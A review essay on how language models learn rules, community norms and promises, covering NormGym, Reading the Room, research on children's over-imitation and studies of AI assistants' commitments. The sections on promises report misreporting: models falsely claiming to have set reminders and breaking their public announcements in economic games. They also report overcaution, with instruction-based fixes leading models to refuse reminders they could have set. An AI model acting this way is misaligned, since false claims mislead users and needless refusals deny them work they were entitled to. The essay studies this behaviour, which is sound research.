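If a model has learned the rules of a game and not just its usual moves, it should adapt when the rules change. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this in chess by swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asking models whether a series of opening moves was legal. GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal set-up. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and later models are much better at ordinary chess. The result doesn't show whether those later models could handle the swap.

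In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to infer the rules for invented chess-like pieces, such as a rule that a piece moves exactly two squares diagonally. Written reasoning could make models worse at this, although it greatly helped GPT-5 apply the known rules of chess. Inferring a rule and applying it may therefore be separate abilities.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) show how a network can handle two sets of rules at once. They trained small networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, players may place discs on the same squares as usual, but only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. The same sequence of moves can therefore produce different boards, depending on the game. In Searle's terms, the act X is the same, but its result depends on the context C.

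The network represented both games' boards in largely the same way. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as a probe trained on that game. But the network also had a separate internal signal for which game it was following. The researchers tested this signal on lists of moves that fitted both games. Of the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the signal towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards the variant lowered it to 1%.

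This is good evidence that a network can represent the context separately from the board and use it to decide which rules apply. But the network had learned from 20 million games of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show that it could adopt a new rule just by being told it. Like Othello-GPT, it had also seen only legal games.

### Letters that become a language

Large language models can follow at least some new rules from a description alone. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with letter pairs that are rare in English. They asked for stories of about 20 sentences under three conditions. In one, the prompt contained none of the pairs. In another, it included them with a request for an ordinary English story. In the third, it described them as morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, in a new language, but gave no examples of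 that language.

Each model wrote 50 stories per condition, and the researchers removed any commentary surrounding the stories. The table shows the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median story.

| Role of the rare pairs | Requested story | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Ordinary English | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Merely shown | Ordinary English | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
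| Parts of a new language | In the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

The large difference between the last two rows shows that these models responded to what the prompt said about the letters. If they had simply repeated unusual letters from the prompt, the two rows should look similar. Llama, which had no extra training to follow instructions, did not use the pairs reliably more often when they formed a language than when the prompt only showed them.

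In one sense the letter pairs gained a new status, since they now counted as parts of words. But the requested output also changed, from an English story to a story in the new language. A model could produce these results by following the request to write with certain letters, without treating those letters as morphemes. The experiment shows that models can follow an unusual instruction, but it can't show that the change of status caused the results.

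A better comparison would use the same request in both prompts. Researchers could give a model a page containing the rare pairs and ask it to correct the spelling. In one prompt, they would tell the model that the pairs are morphemes in the writer's language, and in the other, that the pairs come from a faulty keyboard. A model that understood the difference should keep the pairs in the first case and remove them in the second.

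## What do tests of norm learning show?

In the experiments with games, the models had either read about the rules or trained on millions of legal moves. A new employee has neither advantage with an office's unwritten rules, and has to learn them by watching what colleagues do and who gets a frown. Normative competence is the ability to learn from a community's behaviour and sanctions which norms it enforces, and then to act on them. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured this ability in language models and found it limited. Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University worked on both, so the results aren't fully independent.

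### Norms that no model has read about

Both studies use "silly" norms, so that a model can't rely on what it has read. The term comes from earlier work by Hadfield and others, and means arbitrary rules that a community still enforces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 of them for *NormGym*, such as a rule that everyone must walk clockwise around the edge of a room. The 48 norms in *Reading the Room* govern written messages. Some require an unusual symbol, such as a dagger, and others an invented word, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Real communities also have many silly norms, such as dress codes and ways of greeting, and often enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

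A model could satisfy a few of the 48 norms without learning anything about the community, because they require phrases that chatbots sometimes write unprompted. One norm requires every message to begin with "Great question!" and another requires the phrase "As an AI language model".

A silly norm can be regulative, like driving on the left, or constitutive, like the bishop's diagonal move. A test that uses silly norms can therefore show that a model has learned something new, but not what kind of rule it has learned.

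### A café with an unwritten rule

NormGym is a set of simple simulated places, each drawn as a grid of squares. The model being tested controls a newcomer, who shares a café with five to nine other customers in orange, green or blue shirts. At each step, the newcomer can move one square up, down, left or right, or wait. It has two goals: to reach a place such as the counter or a seat, and then to leave. The café also has one hidden norm, from one of four families:

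- **Access (12 norms)** concerns where customers may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- **Procedure (11 norms)** concerns how or when they may act. For example, customers may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination (16 norms)** concerns the shape of the queue. For example, it must start one step to the left of the counter and then run straight back.
- **Allocation (11 norms)** concerns who gets what. For example, orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door.

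The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. Simple planning programs control the other customers. All but one know the norm, and that one ignores it, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance. A red cross appears for one step on any customer who breaks the norm. Each violation deducts 20 points and each goal earns 10, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. After every move, the model also reports its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

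The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. In each episode the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck. Because it could still avoid every violation by standing still, the main measure, joint success, requires it to reach both goals without ever breaking the norm. This requirement proved necessary when the researchers trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error. The networks chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they did nothing else.

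### How well the models did

The table shows the percentage of café tests that ended in joint success.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
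| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places (51.3%) as in the café, so it had learned more than a safe route around one room. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled, to 90.7%, when the researchers told it the norm. Its main difficulty was therefore discovering the norm, rather than navigating or obeying the norm once it knew it.

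The human figure of 88.0% is based on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The researchers kept only the best result because they wanted to check that people could learn the norms at all. The figure shows that most of the norms are learnable, but not that an ordinary person would beat Claude Opus 5.

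### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written guess from 1 to 7 against the true norm to see when the models learned it. Thirty people reviewed 300 of these grades and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and seeing red crosses.

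Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw somebody else get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw people complying. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that customers must keep more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other customers broke this imaginary rule 173 times without penalty, but the model did not drop it until it got a cross itself. Most human participants reported learning either mainly by watching others or about equally by watching others and by making mistakes.

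Some of this difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. In the published prompts, the model gets a written note when it breaks the norm itself, and its memory records these violations. Another customer's violation appears only as a cross in the current picture, so the evidence is gone one step later unless the model mentions the cross in its reasoning. This can't easily explain the 173 moves, though. The model's memory covers all the customers' positions over the last ten steps, which at that rate should have included about 30 counterexamples at any one time.

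Training did little to improve performance in the full test. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which belonged to the same four families. The best of four training methods taught it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether another customer's move broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4%, little better than guessing, to 83.6%. But its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes, and other customers' behaviour still had almost no effect on its guesses. The model had learned to judge a move when given the history and asked, but it rarely did so unasked. The researchers trained only one small model, so the result is weak evidence about whether training would help a large one.

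### No dagger, no answer

*Reading the Room* places a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a newcomer in a discussion with two copies of a stronger model, GPT-5 nano. All three answer difficult multiple-choice questions, first alone and then over three rounds in which they would normally read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. But the two established agents share a hidden norm, such as including a dagger symbol in every message. If the newcomer's last message has a dagger, they send it their reasoning. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when it can see the others' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm. Over 50 questions, it starts by watching the other two talk and then takes part more and more often.

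Remembering past discussions was not enough. When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, it rarely followed the norm, even if a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The researchers therefore added what they call a normative module, a further model that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four versions:

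- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble earlier conversations between the established agents.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to follow it.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with silence.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each established agent believes the norm is, and how strongly that agent enforces it.

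The modules helped considerably, but the results depended heavily on which model did the editing. Averaged over the four versions, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 nano. Compliance was 60.8% for norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17.2% for those that required using a word an exact number of times.

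One comparison casts doubt on how much of this was rule learning. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the norm of beginning every message with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but followed an otherwise identical norm using "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A model that had worked out the rule should have followed both about equally often, so its success may have depended on how easily it could produce each word.

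### Lightning bolts, stars and sonnets

People in real communities do many things that nobody requires. The researchers imitated this by giving individual agents harmless habits that the others did not enforce. In one debate, the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, and the words "side" and "velmish". Copying such unnecessary behaviour, known as over-imitation, was common. The models that followed the true norm most often also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less.

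Some of this copying followed the model's instructions. Under the Direct Edit prompt, the model has to make the message consistent with patterns in the earlier conversations, which include these habits. But under the Theory of Mind prompt, it has to look for something that every established agent does, so that module violates its instructions when it treats one agent's habit as a rule.

The researchers next made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet before answering. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that knew what the community enforced would leave out the sonnet and keep the dagger. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for almost every combination of model and module. Each fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had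 followed norms best.

*Reading the Room* concludes that the models went on copying despite the downside. That inference from the fall in the other two scores is plausible, but the sonnets also filled the earlier conversations with text, which may have made the real norm harder to spot. Counting how often the newcomer wrote part of a sonnet would give more direct evidence.

### What children copy

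The argument of *Reading the Room* relies on a comparison with children, who also over-imitate. It cites a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying left them materially worse off. On this view, children copy odd behaviour because they suspect it is a norm, and they stop when they have a good reason to.

*Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by the same group of psychologists. They showed three games to 95 children aged three or five. In one game, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. Half of the children had already seen how to ring the bell, and the adult told them she was now going to "dax". She told the others she was going to ring the bell. A puppet then played twice, once with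 the useless step and once without it, and the bell rang both times.

Every child copied a useless step in at least one of the three games, and most kept doing so even after the puppet had managed without it. The children were much more selective in protesting than in copying. They protested on 29% of the turns when the puppet left out the useless step and almost never when it included it. They also protested more when the game was called daxing. Some protested after the bell had rung, when they could see that the clock hand made no difference to the result.

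This comes close to a constitutive rule. Like the children in the daxing experiments with the block and the board, these children seem to have treated the step as part of what daxing is, which would mean that the puppet had rung the bell without daxing. Keupp and colleagues compare this with football, where players must not carry the ball into the goal even though that would be easier than kicking it. In a later review, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) interpret such protests as a sign that children think the demonstration shows how everyone should perform the activity.

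Copying alone does not show why a child turns the clock hand. She might think it helps to ring the bell, want to be like the adult, or see it as part of daxing. Keupp and colleagues used children's protests to decide between these explanations, since only the last gives a child a reason to correct a puppet that has already rung the bell. The newcomers in the two studies of language models could not correct anyone, so their copying is as ambiguous as a child's would be without the protests.

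The contrast between selective children and indiscriminate models is also less sharp than it appears, because people don't always copy selectively. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes children as "highly selective imitators" who copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention. But *Why do children overimitate?* describes experiments by Derek Lyons and colleagues in which children kept performing useless actions under time pressure, even when they risked losing a competition. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both adults and children copied irrelevant actions at high rates when they didn't know they were in an experiment.

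### Do the two studies disagree about copying?

NormGym includes a test of whether the model simply copies others, with a more favourable result. The researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other customers an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation does not explain its success.

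The model did worse on the other two norms, each of which banned using a particular door. In one case it inferred from the pauses that customers were queueing and giving way to one another, and it missed the rule about the door. It had made up a rule to explain the pausing rather than adopting the pausing itself as the norm.

The studies' results probably differ mostly because of what they tested. The check in NormGym used one strong model and only norms it had already mastered. The models in *Reading the Room* were mostly smaller and often hadn't found the norm even without distractions. A model that already knows the norm is probably less likely to be misled by them.

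The joint success measure could also hide some copying. A newcomer who paused after every move would reach the door later, but usually still in time, and would break no norm, so it could still score 100%. The written guesses are better evidence of copying. In the main experiment, 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses were additions that the true norm did not imply. For one of the queueing norms, the model correctly described the shape of the queue but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. This is much like adding a star and "velmish" to a rule about lightning bolts. Even the strongest model tested seems better at including the real norm among its guesses than at leaving everything else out.

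### A rule against jumping the queue

Both studies measure whether a model finds out what a community enforces. For the question of constitutive rules, it also matters what happens when somebody fails to follow the norm. In NormGym the answer is part of the mathematical definition of the test. The chance of each possible next state, written T(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state s and the agents' actions a. The hidden norm does not appear in it. The norm affects the newcomer only through the penalty:

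```
reward = task reward − 20 × sanction
```

The sanction is 1 if the newcomer's move broke the norm and 0 otherwise. If the researchers swap one norm for another, different customers get red crosses, but every move has the same result. Somebody can still leave through a forbidden door or sit in a forbidden seat. The norms are therefore regulative by design. Hart's subtraction leads to the same conclusion, since every forbidden act would still succeed without the sanctions.

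In these tests, even the queueing norm works as a ban. A place in a queue is a status, because it gives a person the right to go before everyone behind her. The norm that the queue starts to the left of the counter could therefore mean that standing there *counts as* being next. But Li and colleagues also ran a program that ignored the norms and always took the shortest route, and it reached both of its goals in every test, including those with queues. A customer who jumps the queue gets a cross and is served anyway. A model that avoids the cross would get the same score whether it treated the queue as an order of turns or merely as a path that it has to walk along.

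The models in NormGym made the least use of other people's behaviour as evidence, and this could handicap them more with constitutive rules than with regulative ones. Nobody punishes a woman for making a will without witnesses, and often nobody notices the mistake until much later. A learner that relies on its own penalties would therefore learn little from such cases. It would have to watch whether other people later treat the will as valid. This is a conjecture that nobody has tested.

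A fairly small change to the tests would make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of rule. Researchers could build two cafés with the same layout and queue, and a few seats reserved for customers who have been served. In the café with a ban, staff serve anyone who reaches the counter, but queue-jumpers get a red cross. In the café with a validity rule, nobody gets a cross, and reaching the counter counts as being served only for the person at the head of the queue. If Dana walks past three waiting people to the counter, in the first café she gets a red cross but has been served, so she can use a reserved seat. In the second she gets no cross, but she has not been served and cannot use one.

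| Question | Café with a ban | Café with a validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did Dana reach the counter? | Yes | Yes |
| Has she been served? | Yes | No |
| Does she get a red cross? | Yes | No |
| May she take a reserved seat? | Yes | No |

The reserved seats test whether the model understands that being served changes what Dana may do next. Without them, the counter in the café with a validity rule would work like a locked door, and a model could learn to approach it from the left as a plain fact about the building. Researchers would also have to rewrite the prompt, which currently includes a 20-point penalty for a newcomer who breaks a norm. The penalty in effect identifies the norm as regulative before the model has seen anyone move.

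### What the silence means

It is less clear whether the rule in *Reading the Room* is constitutive or regulative. When the newcomer leaves out the dagger, the established agents may stay silent to punish a rude but genuine contribution, or because they don't regard the message as a contribution at all, much as a court might not respond to a claim on the wrong form. The researchers describe the silence as a sanction. But in either case the newcomer sees the same two words and adding the dagger works, so its behaviour can't show how it understands the rule.

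The experiment does contain one clear rule about validity, though the researchers did not set out to study it. The newcomer's instructions require it to put each reply between two tags and warn that anything outside them is "discarded and never read". Text outside the tags isn't part of the reply, so it gets no rebuke. But the instructions state this rule, so the newcomer doesn't have to learn it from the community.

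Researchers could separate the two meanings of the silence by having the group settle each question by a vote, so that a message can count as a vote as well as get a reply. One community would punish a missing dagger by refusing to answer the newcomer, but would still count its vote. Another would answer the newcomer as usual but leave its vote out of the total. The newcomer would get no explanation, only a record of earlier messages, replies and results.

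Suppose one of the two established agents then chooses A, the other chooses B, and the newcomer chooses B in a message without a dagger. In the community that punishes, B wins by two votes to one, and the others stop speaking to the newcomer. In the community that discounts the vote, the others stay friendly, but the result is a tie. Researchers could ask the newcomer what the group has decided. A model that had learned only to include the dagger could always follow the norm in both communities and still be unable to answer.

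## Do models understand what a promise does?

Promises are easier to study than votes, because a successful promise leaves one person owing something to another, while a vote that fails to count may go unnoticed until someone adds up the total. If an AI assistant tells Alice that it will book her a meeting room, researchers can change what happens before the booking and see whether the assistant keeps track of what it owes and to whom. Four studies from 2026 use promises, or something close to them. Two come largely from one research team and two from another, so their results are less independent than those of four separate teams would be.

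### The parts of a promise

Computer scientists who design groups of cooperating programs often treat a promise as a record with a few fixed parts. Munindar Singh described commitments this way in 1999. Two of the studies, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), build on his account. Wei and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a company chat that has promised to book Alice a room called Maple.

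| Part | In Alice's case |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The assistant |
| Creditor | Alice |
| Action | Booking Maple for Friday |
| Condition | The agenda for the meeting is final |
| Time window | Before the meeting on Friday |
| Release | Alice, or someone she has named, calls it off |

The philosopher David Owens, whom Wei and colleagues cite, holds that the person who received a promise has the power to release the promisor from it. Singh gives that power to the creditor or to the institution whose policies govern the promise, such as Alice's company.

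Releasing someone from a promise depends on its own constitutive rule. If Alice writes "don't book Maple", her message counts as a release, and the assistant no longer owes her a room. If her colleague Bob writes the same words, he breaks no rule, but his message doesn't count as a release, and the assistant still owes Alice the room.

Standing to release someone from a promise is therefore different from rank. A junior colleague whom Alice has asked to decide has that standing, even though Alice's manager Carol may not. Standing is also specific to each promise, so Bob may be able to call off one booking but not the next.

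### Calling off Alice's room

To test whether models follow this rule, Wei and colleagues built a simulated company chat. Alice asks for the room, and in a scripted reply the assistant promises to book it once the agenda is final. Other colleagues then chat and ask the assistant unrelated questions. In most conditions somebody also tries to call off the booking. When an automatic message announces that the agenda is final, the model has to decide whether to book the room.

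The chat has fifteen conditions. The table groups them by who speaks and what they try to do.

| What happens before the agenda is final | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | Book the room |
| Alice cancels, directly or with a hint | Drop the booking |
| A colleague whom Alice has named to decide cancels, directly or with a hint | Drop the booking and tell Alice |
| Alice's manager cancels, directly or with a hint | Book the room |
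| Another colleague cancels, directly or with a hint | Book the room |
| A bot posts a cancellation | Book the room |
| The manager or a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled | Ask Alice |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague tells the assistant to go ahead after all | Leave the room unbooked |
| A colleague claims, truly or falsely, that Maple is closed on Friday | Check whether it is |

Simple rules of thumb fail on some cases in this table. A model that obeys whoever spoke last will drop the booking when Bob cancels it and make it when Bob revives it. A model that obeys whoever ranks highest will wrongly obey Carol and ignore the colleague Alice named. The claim that Maple is closed is different because anyone, regardless of standing, can supply evidence that a promise has become impossible to keep.

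The researchers crossed the fifteen conditions with eight tasks, three wordings, two chat lengths, and the presence or absence of a company policy on who may cancel, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They used the room booking and one other task to tune their prompts. All the rates below come from the other six tasks, such as ordering equipment or deploying software.

### Two opposite mistakes

Without a stated policy, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did the promised task in 69% of runs after the creditor directly cancelled it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, never made this mistake, but it dropped the task in 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague directly cancelled it. The table shows how often each of the six models did the task.

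| Model | Nobody cancelled (should do it) | Creditor cancelled (should not) | Colleague cancelled (should do it) | Colleague revived it (should not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 69% | 75% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 92% | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 39% | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64% | 8% | 33% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 0% | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% | 0% | 17% | 8% |

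A model that applied the creditor rule perfectly would never do the task when the creditor cancelled and would always do it when a colleague cancelled. The largest difference between these two columns is only 25 percentage points, for GPT-6 Luna. Qwen3.5-9B often does the task when a colleague cancels, as it should, but it does the task almost as often when the creditor cancels. If the researchers had tested only colleagues' cancellations, they might have concluded that it respected Alice's rights.

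In one transcript, Qwen3.5-9B replies to Alice's cancellation with "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." A few turns later, when the agenda is final, it books Maple anyway. The model recognises the release, but its later behaviour doesn't reflect what the release changed.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 83% applies only to direct cancellations by a colleague. The model asked the creditor first in 92% of runs when the colleague merely hinted that the task was unnecessary, and in 97% when the notice came from a bot. Across all messages from colleagues and bots, it dropped the task without asking in 28% of runs. One of the six tasks was also faulty, because it required posting an announcement whose text nobody had supplied. GPT-6.1 Sol reasonably asked for the text instead of inventing it, which accounts for all its failures when nobody cancelled.

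When GPT-6.1 Sol had reason to be unsure whether the creditor had cancelled, the rank of the person reporting it affected whether the model checked. It asked the creditor in 89% of runs when the report came from a colleague. It never asked when the report came from the creditor's manager, even though a manager can be as wrong as anyone else about what the creditor wants.

Most models also did the task when Bob, a colleague, revived it after Alice, the creditor, had cancelled it. Wei and colleagues count this as an error because Bob has no more power to restore Alice's promise than to cancel it. But as a team member, Bob can presumably ask the assistant to book a room himself, so a model might reasonably treat his message as a new request. That wouldn't explain why Qwen3.5-9B did the task immediately in 83% of its runs, before the condition in the original request had been met, although Bob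 had only told it to go ahead with Alice's request.

### Offices have different customs

One objection is that the researchers decided which answers were correct. In many offices, a colleague who says that a meeting no longer needs a room speaks for everyone who was going to attend. An assistant that accepted Bob's word might understand promises but assume that it worked in such an office. Wei and colleagues partly concede this. Because companies differ, they don't score direct or hinted cancellations by managers when the company has no stated policy.

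The runs with an explicit policy answer much of the objection, because the model no longer has to guess the office's customs. In those runs, the prompt states that only the person who made a request, or someone they have named, can cancel it, and that managers don't automatically have this authority. It also tells the assistant to check with the requester if anyone else tries to cancel.

This largely corrected the stronger models' mistakes. When a colleague directly cancelled the task, GPT-6.1 Sol now did it anyway in 83% of runs, up from 17%, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 75%, up from 11%. Both models still never did the task when the creditor cancelled it. Their earlier mistakes therefore look like the result of a wrong assumption about the workplace that went away when the prompt contradicted it.

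The policy did not reduce the opposite mistake in the smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B did the task after the creditor's own cancellation in 75% of runs with the policy and 69% without it. GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 8% without the policy to 36% with it. Differences between offices don't justify this mistake, since no normal office wants its assistant to order equipment for someone who has just cancelled the order.

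However, a model could follow the policy without grasping who has standing, because the policy contains an instruction as well as a rule about validity. "Check with the requester" is regulative, and obeying it is enough to produce many of the right answers. In a more informative version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the policy with only the principle that a promise belongs to its recipient, and that only the recipient, or someone they name, can release the assistant from it.

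This principle doesn't mention asking anyone, but with it GPT-6.1 Sol asked the creditor after 96% of second-hand reports of a cancellation, up from 44% with neither the policy nor the principle. The model seems to have inferred that if only Alice can release it, Bob's report is only evidence about what Alice did. This is some of the best evidence that a model can derive the right conduct from a statement about who holds a power. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped tasks less often on the word of someone without standing (37% of runs, down from 64%), but it asked the creditor about second-hand reports less often.

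### A ledger of promises

A model that acts on a cancelled promise may have forgotten the cancellation. To separate memory from knowledge of the rule, Wei and colleagues showed the models an accurate note after every message. One version listed the promise, the person it was made to and anyone she had named to decide. Another also recorded whether someone entitled to release the assistant had done so, and neither version came with a policy.

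The note about the creditor reduced wrongful dropping in most models, but it made several models more likely to carry out promises after a valid release. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, counting releases by the creditor and by people she had named. The note still listed the commitment to Alice as open after she had cancelled it, and the model seems to have followed the note. Adding the release to the note lowered Gemma's rate to 32% and GPT-6 Luna's from 37% to 3%.

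Memory is therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. The relevant institutional fact, the release, was in the models' context in these runs, yet Gemma still did the task in almost a third of them and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 58%.

Nobody writes such a note for a real assistant, so the researchers gave five of the models a ledger to keep themselves. Each model could record what it had promised and to whom, and later mark the promise as open, released, done or on hold. Without a policy, the ledger cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out released promises from 67% to 6%, and Gemma's from 53% to 4%.

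The ledger also showed how the models interpreted other people's messages. When someone without standing tried to cancel, GPT-6 Luna recorded a release in 42% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 77% and Llama in 85%. These entries are more direct evidence of misclassification than a missing booking, which could have many causes. Once a wrong entry was in the ledger, the models tended to follow it. Gemma wrongly dropped 55% of tasks with the ledger, compared with 11% without it, after subtracting tasks it would have forgotten anyway.

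Combining the ledger with the policy worked best. GPT-6 Luna no longer recorded any invalid releases, and its overall accuracy rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83%. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, which is within the margin of error.

Letting small models reason before acting had an effect similar to using larger models. With reasoning on and no policy, Gemma carried out released promises in 9% of runs, down from 53%, but its rate of wrongly dropping promises rose from 11% to 46%. Reasoning helped it remember what people had said, but not work out whose words had any effect.

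### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

In the room-booking experiments the assistant could always keep its promise, but many chatbots can't. A chatbot without a scheduler runs only when somebody writes to it, so if it says "I'll remind you tomorrow" and the user doesn't write again, it won't send the reminder. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment.

They collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a software test finishes. Each request went to the models in five setups. The assistant had either no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, or the basic tools plus one of three additions: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff. The researchers counted three kinds of failure:

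- **Empty promise:** the assistant promises something it has no means of doing.
- **False claim:** it reports that it has set a reminder or saved a preference when it hasn't.
- **Promise without the tool call:** it has the right tool and promises to act, but never uses the tool.

With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, and its rate was lower mostly because it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The main uncertainties affect the exact figures but are unlikely to account for the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the responses, including its own, and when people checked a sample, they found the grading too harsh on the open-weight models. Even if every disputed failure is counted as a success, those models failed in at least 31.5% of responses.

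The rate also depends on what users ask for. Without tools, the open-weight models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, but only about 19% of requests to monitor an event. The researchers wrote many of the requests themselves, including nearly all the memory ones, because they could find few in existing collections. The 45.9% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often chatbots in general make empty promises.

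With a scheduler, the open-weight models' failures fell to 14.8%. Of the promises they could have kept by calling it, such as "I'll remind you at nine", they still made 7.6% without doing so. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked for details such as a time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 1.2%.

### Void or merely defective

Tang and colleagues treat a promise as sound only if the assistant has some way of keeping it, in line with the idea that promising has felicity conditions. But a promise can be defective and still count as a promise. A man who promises a friend a lift, not knowing that someone has stolen his car, has arguably still promised, and he is obliged at least to call the friend when he finds out.

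"A colleague will call you back" fails more clearly as a promise, because on Searle's account nobody can promise what someone else will do. Such remarks made up 1.3% of the open-weight models' promises when they acted as general assistants without tools, but 27.3% when the prompt gave them the role of customer support staff. None of these remarks were empty when the models could open a ticket for the human team, because the staff would act on it.

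Many empty promises may show only that a model misunderstands its own situation, rather than what a promise is. Adding a short paragraph of facts to the prompt, including that the assistant could not act between messages, reduced the failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. The remaining failures are more revealing because, unless the grader was mistaken, the model had been told it couldn't act later and still promised to, or claimed to have arranged it already.

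Tang and colleagues compared this paragraph with two stronger fixes. One was a set of instructions, including one never to promise a later action without first scheduling it. The other automatically checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the open-weight models. Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant could have carried out.

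| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the setup | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The instructions show the weakness of teaching promises through dos and don'ts. They greatly reduced empty promises, but they also led models to refuse reminders they could have set with one tool call. Models that do this resemble a person who has learned only Searle's restrictions on saying "I promise". Rewriting caused less over-refusal with a scheduler, but increased over-refusal by 5 points with a memory tool. Because it changed only the wording of the reply, it made the assistant more honest about having arranged nothing but never set a missing reminder.

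### Fish, dinner and broken announcements

Users might worry more about assistants that break their promises than about confused ones. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games from economics and found that the models departed from their public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. All nine models are now at least a generation old.

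In one game, three players fish in a lake. Each catches up to five fish, and if the total is more than nine, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing. Suppose a model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the other players have each announced four. If everyone keeps to this, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, it gets one fish and saves the lake for everybody. The study counts this as breaking a promise, but puts it in a category for deviations that benefit the model without harming the group.

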